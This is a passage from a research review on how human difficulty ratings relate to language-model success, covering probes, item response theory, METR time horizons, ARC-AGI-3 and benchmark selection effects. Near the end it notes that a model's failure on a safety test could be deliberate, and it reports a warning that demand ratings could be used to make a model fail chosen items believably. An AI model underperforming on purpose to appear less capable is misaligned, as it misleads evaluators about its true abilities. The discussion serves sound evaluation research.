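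Kordi and colleagues think that human measures made earlier results too optimistic, because a group that people call hard contains many items that models find easy. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues got similar results with a seventh measure of difficulty that came from models. Three other differences probably matter at least as much:

- Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest tenth of items with the hardest tenth. For measures such as length, Hase and colleagues compared the bottom 30% with the top 30%, and they too saw signs of a decline when the gap was large.
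- If hard training raises accuracy by 1 point and easy training by 0.9, easy training recovers 90% of the benefit. Kordi and colleagues would record almost no improvement from either, which is roughly what they found on ARC.
- Hase and colleagues often just put about ten examples in the prompt or trained a small add-on. Kordi and colleagues retrained all of a model's parameters, which is more likely to damage abilities it already had.

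To find out how much the measure of difficulty matters, researchers would have to train the same models in the same way on groups defined by each measure. Kordi and colleagues didn't train on groups defined by human labels.

The other evidence they review is mixed. Sun and colleagues (2024) used human difficulty labels and found that training only on easy tasks can beat training on all tasks. Pikus and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty for models instead and found that training on the hardest examples worked best. Both studies used reinforcement learning, so their results may differ because of how they measured difficulty, but they also used different tasks and models.

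### Finding difficulty in a model's internal activity

A model may contain information about what people find hard even if its own failures follow a different pattern. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for this information in 60 models. As a model reads a problem, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

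predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Lugoloobi and Russell chose the weights that best predicted the known difficulty of 400 problems, then tested them on another 100. They repeated this five times so that each of the 500 problems was in one test. The best probes reached these rank correlations with the labels:

- 0.88 for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), with difficulty estimated from students' results
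- 0.81 for Codeforces programming problems, with difficulty estimated from contestants' results
- 0.58 for GSM8K, with difficulty estimated from models' results

Larger models encoded human difficulty slightly better. A tenfold increase in size cut the distance from a perfect correlation by about 10% for AMC and 14% for Codeforces, but only 5% for GSM8K.

The probes also changed differently during reinforcement learning. Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with rewards for correct answers, which raised its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 64.7% to as much as 76.2%. They fitted new probes after every training step. The AMC probes stayed about as accurate or improved, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers. After they removed the overall trend during training, the model still tended to solve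 more problems at steps where the AMC probe was more accurate, and fewer at steps where the GSM8K probe was more accurate.

The paper concludes that human difficulty labels are a stable signal that gets stronger with training, while labels based on other models' results go out of date as a model improves. This is plausible, but the main experiment is a single training run of one small model. The steps of that run are also far from independent, so the statistical tests overstate how certain these relations are.

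A bigger limitation is that the human and model-derived labels are for different sets of problems. GSM8K contains only school arithmetic, so difficulty may be harder to predict there. Its labels also aren't purely model-derived. They come from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which, according to Kordi and colleagues, searched for the subset of models that best matched human judgements of difficulty.

### Both kinds of difficulty on the same problems

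In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) solved this by measuring both kinds of difficulty on the same set of about 4,000 AMC problems. They measured difficulty for each model by its own success rate over repeated attempts, rather than by results from a pool of models. They also tried to predict both kinds of difficulty from the text of the problem alone, without using a model's activations.

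| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words only | Own success rate: probe | Own success rate: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

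The probes predict human difficulty much better than they predict the model's own success, so the gap in the earlier study didn't come only from using different problems. But a problem's words alone predict human difficulty with a correlation above 0.7. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be topic and vocabulary, which a model can represent without representing what students get wrong.

More reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B's success harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as human and model difficulty diverging. Some of the drop in predictability probably comes from saturation, which leaves less variation in success rates. With only five attempts at each problem, luck accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. The human labels aren't affected because they stay the same at every reasoning level.

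At every reasoning level, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human labels did. The model wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, including ones it could solve reliably. Human difficulty could therefore still help predict how much computation an answer will take, even after it has stopped predicting success.

Models' explicit judgements show a similar contrast. Ballon and colleagues repeatedly asked OpenAI's o3 which of two algebra problems was harder and used its choices to calculate a difficulty score for each of 1,876 problems. The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human labels but at only 0.24 with o3's own errors. Because o3 got 83.5% of the problems right, the second correlation would have been only about 0.67 even if o3 had failed exactly the problems it judged hardest.

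Models may be better at predicting how hard people rate a question than how often people get it wrong. On a Cambridge reading exam, o3's scores correlated at 0.48 with difficulty estimated from candidates' results, well below the 0.80 for human labels in algebra. These are different subjects, though, and GPT-4o supplied some of the algebra labels.

### How the pool of models changes the ranking

Model-derived difficulty depends on which models produced the answers. For example, two pools of 1,000 models each could produce different difficulty estimates for the same two items, a long calculation and a question about an obscure fact.

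| | Long calculation | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of older models | 10% | 30% |
| Success rate of reasoning models | 95% | 50% |
| Pool of 900 older and 100 reasoning models | 18.5% | 32% |
| Pool of 100 older and 900 reasoning models | 86.5% | 48% |

The calculation is the harder item in the first pool and the easier one in the second. It would still rank as harder in almost any random quarter of the first pool, so a stable ranking within one pool doesn't show that another pool would give the same ranking. The near-perfect stability that Kordi and colleagues found therefore shows only that they had enough models. Many leaderboard entries are probably variants of the same few base models, which would make the pool less varied than its size suggests.

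In Lalor and colleagues' results, changing the type of network in the pool changed the correlation between the pool's difficulty estimates and human difficulty from 0.41 to 0.50 on one task. *Easy2Hard-Bench* relied on the same effect by selecting models that agreed with human judges, so its labels can't be used as independent evidence that models and people find the same items hard.

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) estimates such differences by extending IRT to place every model and item on a map. For a given general ability and general difficulty, a model is more likely to solve an item that lies closer to it. The calculation in the example would lie near the reasoning models and far from the older ones. When models have different strengths, the map describes the data better than a single difficulty per item, but it no longer gives one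 difficulty ranking that applies to all models.

Translating an item can also change its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that difficulty estimates from models' answers differ between language versions of the same benchmark, and that poor statistical fit doesn't fully explain the differences.

Difficulty estimates can also go out of date. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a method that estimates item difficulty from one set of models and keeps those values fixed when scoring others. If different items are hard for later models, their scores will partly reflect the strengths and weaknesses of the older models. The two Qwen3 models that Kordi and colleagues tested followed the old ranking on average, but the order of individual items may still have changed.

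### Which measure to use

Results from similar models are usually a better guide than human difficulty labels to whether a model will solve a particular item, and the model's own past results may be better still. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to the model with the best trade-off between expected success and cost. On MATH, this matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

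Difficulty estimated from model results can't show on its own whether models struggle with the same things as people. If an evaluator sorts items by how many models failed them and a new model does worse on the hard ones, this shows that the new model tends to fail the same items as other models. The result would be the same whether people found those items hard or easy.

The Rasch formula also can't distinguish between tasks that no model has solved, which are the ones forecasters most need to compare. It ranks two unsolved projects as equally hard, even if one would take a person a week and the other a year. Human completion time can still separate them, and people can estimate it before any model has tried either project. Ballon and colleagues' method also works on unsolved problems, but their results suggest that it would mostly reproduce human opinions about difficulty.

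Evaluators can combine human and model measures of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks uses both human completion time and models' results, so it can estimate the difficulty of even a task that no model has attempted. The same approach could work for exam questions, with student solve rates in place of completion times.

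## Questions that people find easy and models miss

Language models can fail on questions that people find easy, even when their success rate falls as human difficulty rises. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024). They tested three families of language models on five kinds of task and rated how hard each item was for people. The models succeeded less often on harder items, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. Larger models improved mostly on the harder items.

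The data researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner told Science Media Centre Spain that the larger models also tended to give plausible wrong answers where they could have avoided the question. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert argued that users can't be expected to catch these errors, because they trust models too much and miss wrong answers at every level of difficulty.

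A correlation can't reveal errors of this kind. Suppose a model solves 100%, 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the items at five levels of human difficulty. If it then fails a tenth of the items it could otherwise solve at each level, its success rates become 90%, 81%, 63%, 36% and 9%. The correlation between level and success rate is −0.98 in both cases, because every rate has shrunk by the same proportion. But the model now fails one in ten of the easiest items instead of none.

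### Easy questions, sixteen times over

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested are now very old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

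The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants with different names, wording or layout. Four people attempted each original with pen and paper, and Kelly and colleagues kept the family only if at least three of the four got it right.

Each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The main score is much stricter. It is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. The best five averaged 86% on this score. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last with 19%.

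Some drop is inevitable when one error in 16 counts as failure. With a single-try accuracy of 97.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra would get a whole family right only about 70% of the time if its errors fell at random. It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the rest came from questions that it failed only sometimes.

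Different models often fail the same question. In one family of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 errors. The versions are meant to be equally easy, so human difficulty would not have predicted that most errors would fall on one of them, although only the original questions were tested on people.

Kelly and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5.2, classify the wrong answers. It attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model gave almost the same share. Many of the images are AI-generated, but people did better on the picture questions than on any other kind, so bad images probably aren't the main cause.

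Extra reasoning does little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following families fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Its score on vision families fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

The best models still scored higher than individual people on the original questions. The models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, while people got 90.8% right, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that people did worst on. Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right, so we can't compare the 86% with a human figure.

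### Games without instructions

A gap between people and models can also close quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one. A typical person might solve far fewer, though six or more of the ten finished many of the games.

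The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

The human action count comes from people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that doesn't finish scores zero. The foundation stops a model at five times the human count, so a model that finished every level just within this limit would score 4%. At launch in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, which means they failed to finish most levels.

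| 2026 | Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports the July score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the two standard scores for November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

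In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), these two changes had already made a large difference to GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with the changes. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so part of the models' apparent weakness came from how they were tested.

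With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Between March and September, the games went from nearly impossible to easy for the best model, while their difficulty for people stayed the same. An item that is easy for people but hard for models one year may no longer be hard for models the next.

Systems built for the games also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that uses an open-weight model and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It ran on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. That result is weaker evidence of how hard the games are for a general-purpose model.

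Even among tests meant to be easy for people, the ones that take people longer can be harder for AI systems. Tasks in the first ARC benchmark take people about 30 seconds, and those in the second take about 300 seconds. The top competition score was 53.5% on the first benchmark in 2024 and 24% on the second a year later.

### Counting zeros

Economists who study effort often pay people to do tedious tasks. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on screenshots of eight of these tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

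| Task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find two numbers in a grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decode seven digits into letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Transcribe distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy a string of symbols and spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Solve a small sudoku | 25.0% |

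Belotti and colleagues point out that economists have traditionally considered addition demanding and counting zeros a task that takes little thought. Models reverse that order, having more trouble with the counting. But the study didn't test people, and the reversal may depend on how human difficulty is measured. Counting 150 digits probably takes a person longer than adding three numbers, so ranking the tasks by human completion time would give the same order as the models' results.

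Counting also requires reading every digit correctly. A model that reads each digit correctly 99.1% of the time has only about a 26% chance of reading all 150 correctly. The models had at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) for their reasoning and answer, which may have been too few for some models to check every digit. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still counted correctly 85% of the time, so the average of 27% partly reflects weaker models.

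### Common words that models don't find

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* has much better human data, with results from 10,000 people for each of 58 word puzzles. The puzzles come from the New York Times game Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. The study compares the human results with those of 39 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting.

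| Word | People who found it | Model configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| toon | 92% | 92% |
| data | 91% | 94% |
| papa | 89% | 96% |
| annotation | 86% | 97% |
| illicit | 84% | 98% |

Weak models explain only part of the high miss rates. Thirty of the 39 configurations use Qwen3, a family of small open models, and the best of these found only 23% of a puzzle's words on average. But the stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, also usually missed the word "data". It appeared in five puzzles, and the models found it in about 12 of 195 attempts. Even if all 12 successes came from the stronger models, they missed it in at least 73% of their 45 attempts.

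The study suggests that models prefer likely sequences of letters, which makes them more likely to miss words with doubled or repeated letters. It didn't test this explanation. The human figures may also be too high, since players can look up the first two letters of the words they haven't found.

These words are extreme cases from a list of 2,007. Across the whole list, human and model difficulty were positively correlated, but weakly enough to allow for many words that nearly everyone finds and models miss.

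### What happens when only failures are kept

Benchmark builders often look for questions that people find easy and models miss. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel failed it at least once in four tries. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an important characteristic of all ARC tasks is that they are easy for humans and hard for AI. Filters like these can sharply lower the correlation between human and model difficulty.

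In a simulated pool of 1,000 items, human and model difficulty are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.7, and models fail the 200 items that are hardest for them. The table shows the average correlation that remains after each filter.

| Items kept | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Items that models fail | 200 | 0.42 |
| Items that models fail, from the easier half for people | 21 | 0.11 |

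The correlation falls because the first filter narrows the range of difficulty for models and the second narrows it for people. A researcher who saw only the last 21 items would conclude that how hard an item is for people is almost unrelated to how hard it is for models. With so few items, the measured correlation would be negative about a third of the time.

The second filter also makes it hard to learn anything from small differences in human difficulty. On the final questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, models did slightly worse on the originals that all four people solved (89%) than on those that three solved (93%). Kelly and colleagues conclude that human agreement doesn't predict model accuracy. But all four people solved 86 of the 136 originals and three solved the other 50, which is the split that chance would produce if every question had the same human solve rate of about 87%,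 so the two groups may hardly differ in difficulty for people.

### How selection can reverse the order

Kelly and colleagues also found that models tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the types on which models were least accurate.

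The human figures come from all 315 candidate questions, before Kelly and colleagues removed the ones that people found hard. But every candidate had already made a model fail, and this selection can make logic questions look harder for people than picture questions. If models are bad at pictures, a simple picture question is enough to make one fail, but if they are good at logic, the writer needs a harder logic question, which more people will also get wrong.

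Suppose the simulated pool contains 500 picture questions and 500 text questions. The two kinds are equally hard for people, but picture questions are one standard deviation harder for models. The overall correlation is still 0.7. The table shows the fifth of the pool that is hardest for models, with difficulty in standard deviations above the full pool's average.

| | Questions kept | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models |
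|---|---|---|---|
| Picture questions | 170 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| Text questions | 29 | 1.61 | 1.23 |

After selection, text questions are much harder than picture questions for people, but somewhat easier for models. Selection alone produced these opposite rankings, from a pool in which people found the two kinds equally hard.

It is unclear how much of the −0.64 comes from this effect. The models' weakness in vision is real, since selection could not have produced it if models were equally good at everything. The evidence that people find logic harder than pictures is weaker. To settle this, researchers would need to write questions of each type without checking them against models, then test people and models on all of them.

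### What these tests can prove

A single repeatable failure on an easy question disproves the idea that a model can do everything easier than the hardest thing it can do. Choosing questions because models fail them doesn't weaken this evidence, since the claim is only that such failures exist. Even rare failures matter to a developer who wants to know whether a model can safely run without supervision on work that looks simple.

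The tests also show where weaknesses persist. Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues evaluated, 16 were released after the questions were collected, so these models failed questions chosen to make earlier models fail. It is reasonable to compare such models on the same questions and to track progress over time, such as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to 79% in the standard setup.

These tests can't measure how often a model fails ordinary easy questions. Suppose the writers tried ten easy questions for each one that made a model fail, and kept only the ones that did. If a newer model fails 3% of the kept questions and none of the others, it fails only 0.3% of all the easy questions they tried. A random sample of 1,000 easy questions would give an unbiased estimate of that rate, but it would contain only about three failures, too few to show what kinds of question the model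 gets wrong.

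## Why the two orderings agree or differ

Human difficulty predicts model success well on METR's software tasks but poorly on many exam questions and workplace tasks. Part of the agreement probably comes from length, because a long task gives both people and models more chances to make a mistake. Hard items may also require more of the same knowledge and skills from both. Where the orderings differ, the cause may be something that affects only models, such as what their training data included or how well they read images.

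### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same small chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive material:

P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

Ord reasons that models succeed less often on longer tasks because these have more steps, all of which have to succeed. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of one day of human work has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

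METR had a similar idea when it chose human time as its measure. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes human time as a rough proxy for the number of actions in a task, as distinct from the expertise the task needs. The host, Daniel Filan, objects that this leaves out much of what makes a task difficult. For people who know how, solving a simple differential equation may take no longer than multiplying two-digit numbers by hand, but far fewer people can solve the equation.

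Leaving out expertise may make human time a better predictor of model success, because models have read far more than any one person. This may be partly why human time works well on METR's tasks, while student results predict so little on the medical licensing exam. Many of the exam's questions are probably hard for students because they haven't learned a particular fact.

Under Ord's formula, which has a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or 3.1 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that it is four to six times shorter. Models therefore fail more of the short tasks and succeed at more of the long ones than they would at a constant failure rate.

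The failure rate might fall as a task goes on. A later reanalysis of METR's data allowed for this by adding a parameter k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls. The reanalysis found k below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The table shows the difference for a model with a one-hour horizon.

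| Human time | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | under 1% | 9% |

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same gradual decline, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose a model has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 10 minutes. The ratio is 4.5, which is within METR's range, even though the failure rate never changes during any task.

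Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates at different task lengths can't show whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. If METR's curve fits and the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, that risk could be falling, constant or even rising.

### The same steps in a longer task

If a model fails at a constant rate per hour of task length, two runs at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run at a two-hour task with the same failure rate. The model should therefore succeed in both runs at the one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run at the two-hour task.

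In METR's newer data, Zhao found that the typical model was about as likely to succeed at both of two one-hour tasks as at one 1.6-hour task. Taken at face value, this means that the risk of failure rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. The evidence is weaker when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed, because none of the ten leading models' results then rule out a constant failure rate.

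This test also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao checked this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs at the shorter length, but in only 573 of 800 runs when the same chains continued to 48 steps.

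A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse. When its chains grew from 48 to 96 steps, its success rate on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points. Most of Qwen's drop, and about half of gpt-oss-20b's, came from working with longer lists of numbers.

Qwen was even more likely to fail on the later steps. If both halves of a 48-step chain had been equally risky, it would have completed more than half of the chains, but the actual share was about 50 percentage points below that prediction. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports that agents' risk of failure accelerates over a run. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short chain.

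Long tasks can therefore be hard for models both because they have more steps and because each step gets harder in a longer task. These chains are far simpler than real software work, so how much each effect matters there is unknown. Length also can't explain why GPT-5 always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others.

### Demands that people and models share

Two tasks of the same length can require very different abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, each rated for what it demands. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge of different fields.

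Two more scales measure volume and atypicality. Volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests. A final rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

ADeLe splits human difficulty into separate parts, rated on scales from 0 to "5+". Each level up means that about a tenth as many people should succeed. At level 2, a group of 100 people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who succeeds, which implies a solve rate of 3%. At level 3, the group must be 1,000 people, which implies a solve rate of 0.3%. GPT-4o assigned the levels by following written descriptions, so they are not measured solve rates. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

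A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose other demands are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. A model is likely to fail an item if even one of the item's demands is well above the model's ability on that scale.

This can explain why the harder of two items for people is sometimes the easier one for models, even though each item's demands are the same for people and models. Suppose a chemistry question requires level 4 knowledge and little reasoning, while a logic puzzle requires level 4 reasoning and little knowledge. The chemistry question will be harder for a student with level 2 knowledge and level 5 reasoning, and the puzzle will be harder for a large model with level 5 knowledge and level 2 reasoning.

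Differences like these are common among models. In ADeLe, knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improve most with training to reason step by step. Some human limits may hardly matter for models. A commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, suggests that working memory, which limits people on many complicated problems, might be almost irrelevant for a mind with far more of it.

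Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict its results on single items. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions, which is the chance that a random item the language model solved had a higher predicted success than a random item it failed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Information used | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
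|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, atypicality and guessability | 74% | 70% | 64% |
| Six most useful ratings | 81% | 78% | 74% |
| All 19 ratings | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Text of the question, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 84% | 79% | 69% |

The top row comes closest to predicting success from a single difficulty number, since one of its three ratings, volume, is a rating of human time. Human time alone would probably do worse, because the other two ratings add information. Using the full set of ratings improves the result by about 10 percentage points, from 74% to 84%. If half of all attempts succeed and the predictions are normally distributed, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.41 and 0.57 with success on a single attempt. The share of variation explained roughly doubles, from 17% to 33%, but most remains unexplained.

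These results show that the demands predict when models fail. They are weaker evidence that the same demands make items hard for people, because nobody tested people on the whole set. The predictions also get worse on unfamiliar material, especially for models trained to reason. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on new benchmarks.

### Causes specific to models

Training on a similar problem may let a model solve one that most people find very hard. ADeLe's atypicality scale is meant to capture this, but its ratings are based on how common an item seems, not on any model's training data.

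Practice may have a similar effect. Rein told AXRP that METR chose software partly because AI developers concentrate on it, and he accepted that this choice may overstate what models can do elsewhere. He added that if the developers' methods are general, extending them to other work might be fairly easy. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues more broadly that benchmarks tend to contain the tasks that models are best at, which it calls benchmark bias, because tasks with exact, automatically checkable answers are easy both to put in a benchmark and to train on.

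Other failures come from how a model perceives a task or interacts with it, such as the visual errors on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions and the lower ARC-AGI-3 scores in the standard test setup.

A single correlation can't separate these causes from shared demands. A model might do well at school algebra because algebra takes few steps, because it needs little reasoning, or because the web has many worked examples. Researchers can distinguish the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

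| Proposed cause | Possible experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating errors | Put the same steps in a short task and a long one | Equal success on the shared steps, but fewer complete successes on the long task |
| Shared demands | Raise one demand, such as the number of rules to combine | People and models both fail more often |
| Exposure in training | Write new items with the same human solve rates as published ones | Models do worse on the new items and people don't |
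| Checkable practice | Test a model before and after training on checkable tasks | Much larger gains on checkable tasks than on others with similar demands |
| Perception or interface | Present a problem as text and as a picture, or allow typed commands instead of a mouse | The change affects models much more than people |

In a small experiment, METR modified a file search task in a way that slowed people down but helped o1. This suggests that o1's failures on the original version probably had little to do with what people found hard.

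How long a correlation lasts also depends on its cause. It has a good chance of holding for new tasks if it comes from demands that the tasks place on both humans and models, but if it comes from training data, it could weaken as soon as developers train on different material.

### From failing an easier task to failing a harder one

Safety evaluators often can't test a dangerous task directly, so they may test an easier one and treat failure as reassuring. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives an example of this reasoning. If models routinely fail because they can't work out how to use a computer cursor, they probably can't yet work out how to improve themselves recursively either. Written out in full, the argument is:

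1. The model failed the test task.
2. It failed because it can't do the task.
3. People would find the real task harder than the test task.
4. Tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models.
5. So the real task is harder for this model.
6. A model that can't do one task can't do a harder one.
7. So the model will fail the real task.

A failed test doesn't always mean that the model lacks the ability. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts will fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The test setup may also cause the failure, as on ARC-AGI-3. The failure could even be deliberate. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use demand ratings to decide which items a model should get wrong, so that its weaknesses look believable.

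Evaluators may also be wrong about which task is harder for people. METR's expert time estimates are often off by a factor of two or more, and possibly no one has attempted the real task. Even a correct ranking by human time may be a poor guide to difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, found that difficulty for models was roughly flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

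The assumption that models follow the human ordering is only true on average. If difficulties for people and models follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that two tasks have the opposite order for models is

P(reversal) = Φ(−r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

where r is the item-level correlation, d is the gap in human difficulty in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With r = 0.5 and d = 1, the value in brackets is −0.41, and 34% of the distribution lies below it.

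| Correlation | Real task 1 standard deviation harder for people | 2 standard deviations harder | 3 standard deviations harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 21% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 33% | 25% |

One standard deviation in task length can be a very large gap. If METR's original tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, one standard deviation would be a factor of about 28. At a correlation of 0.5, a 28-hour task would still be easier for models than a one-hour task about a third of the time.

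A reversal doesn't necessarily make the model dangerous, because both tasks may be too hard for it. Suppose a model can do half of the tasks that people find as hard as the test task. It could then do 2% of tasks that are one standard deviation harder for people if the correlation is 0.9, and 28% if it is 0.5.

Even when a task really is harder for the model, the model may succeed if it can make many attempts. By METR's formula, with the slope from the o3 example, a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts at a test task would succeed in about 3% of attempts at a task four times as long. If 100 attempts at the longer task were independent, there would be a 96% chance of at least one success. Repeated runs tend to have the same result, so the real chance is usually lower, but an attacker who can keep trying is still much more likely to succeed than one failed test suggests.

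The inference is much stronger when evaluators use many test tasks from the same field as the real task, and when the real task is much harder than the test tasks. If a model fails all of 20 varied tasks that people find equally hard, it can probably do no more than 14% of such tasks. At a correlation of 0.5, it could then do at most about 5% of tasks one standard deviation harder, and about 1% of tasks two standard deviations harder. Staying within one field also avoids treating poor mouse control as evidence about programming.

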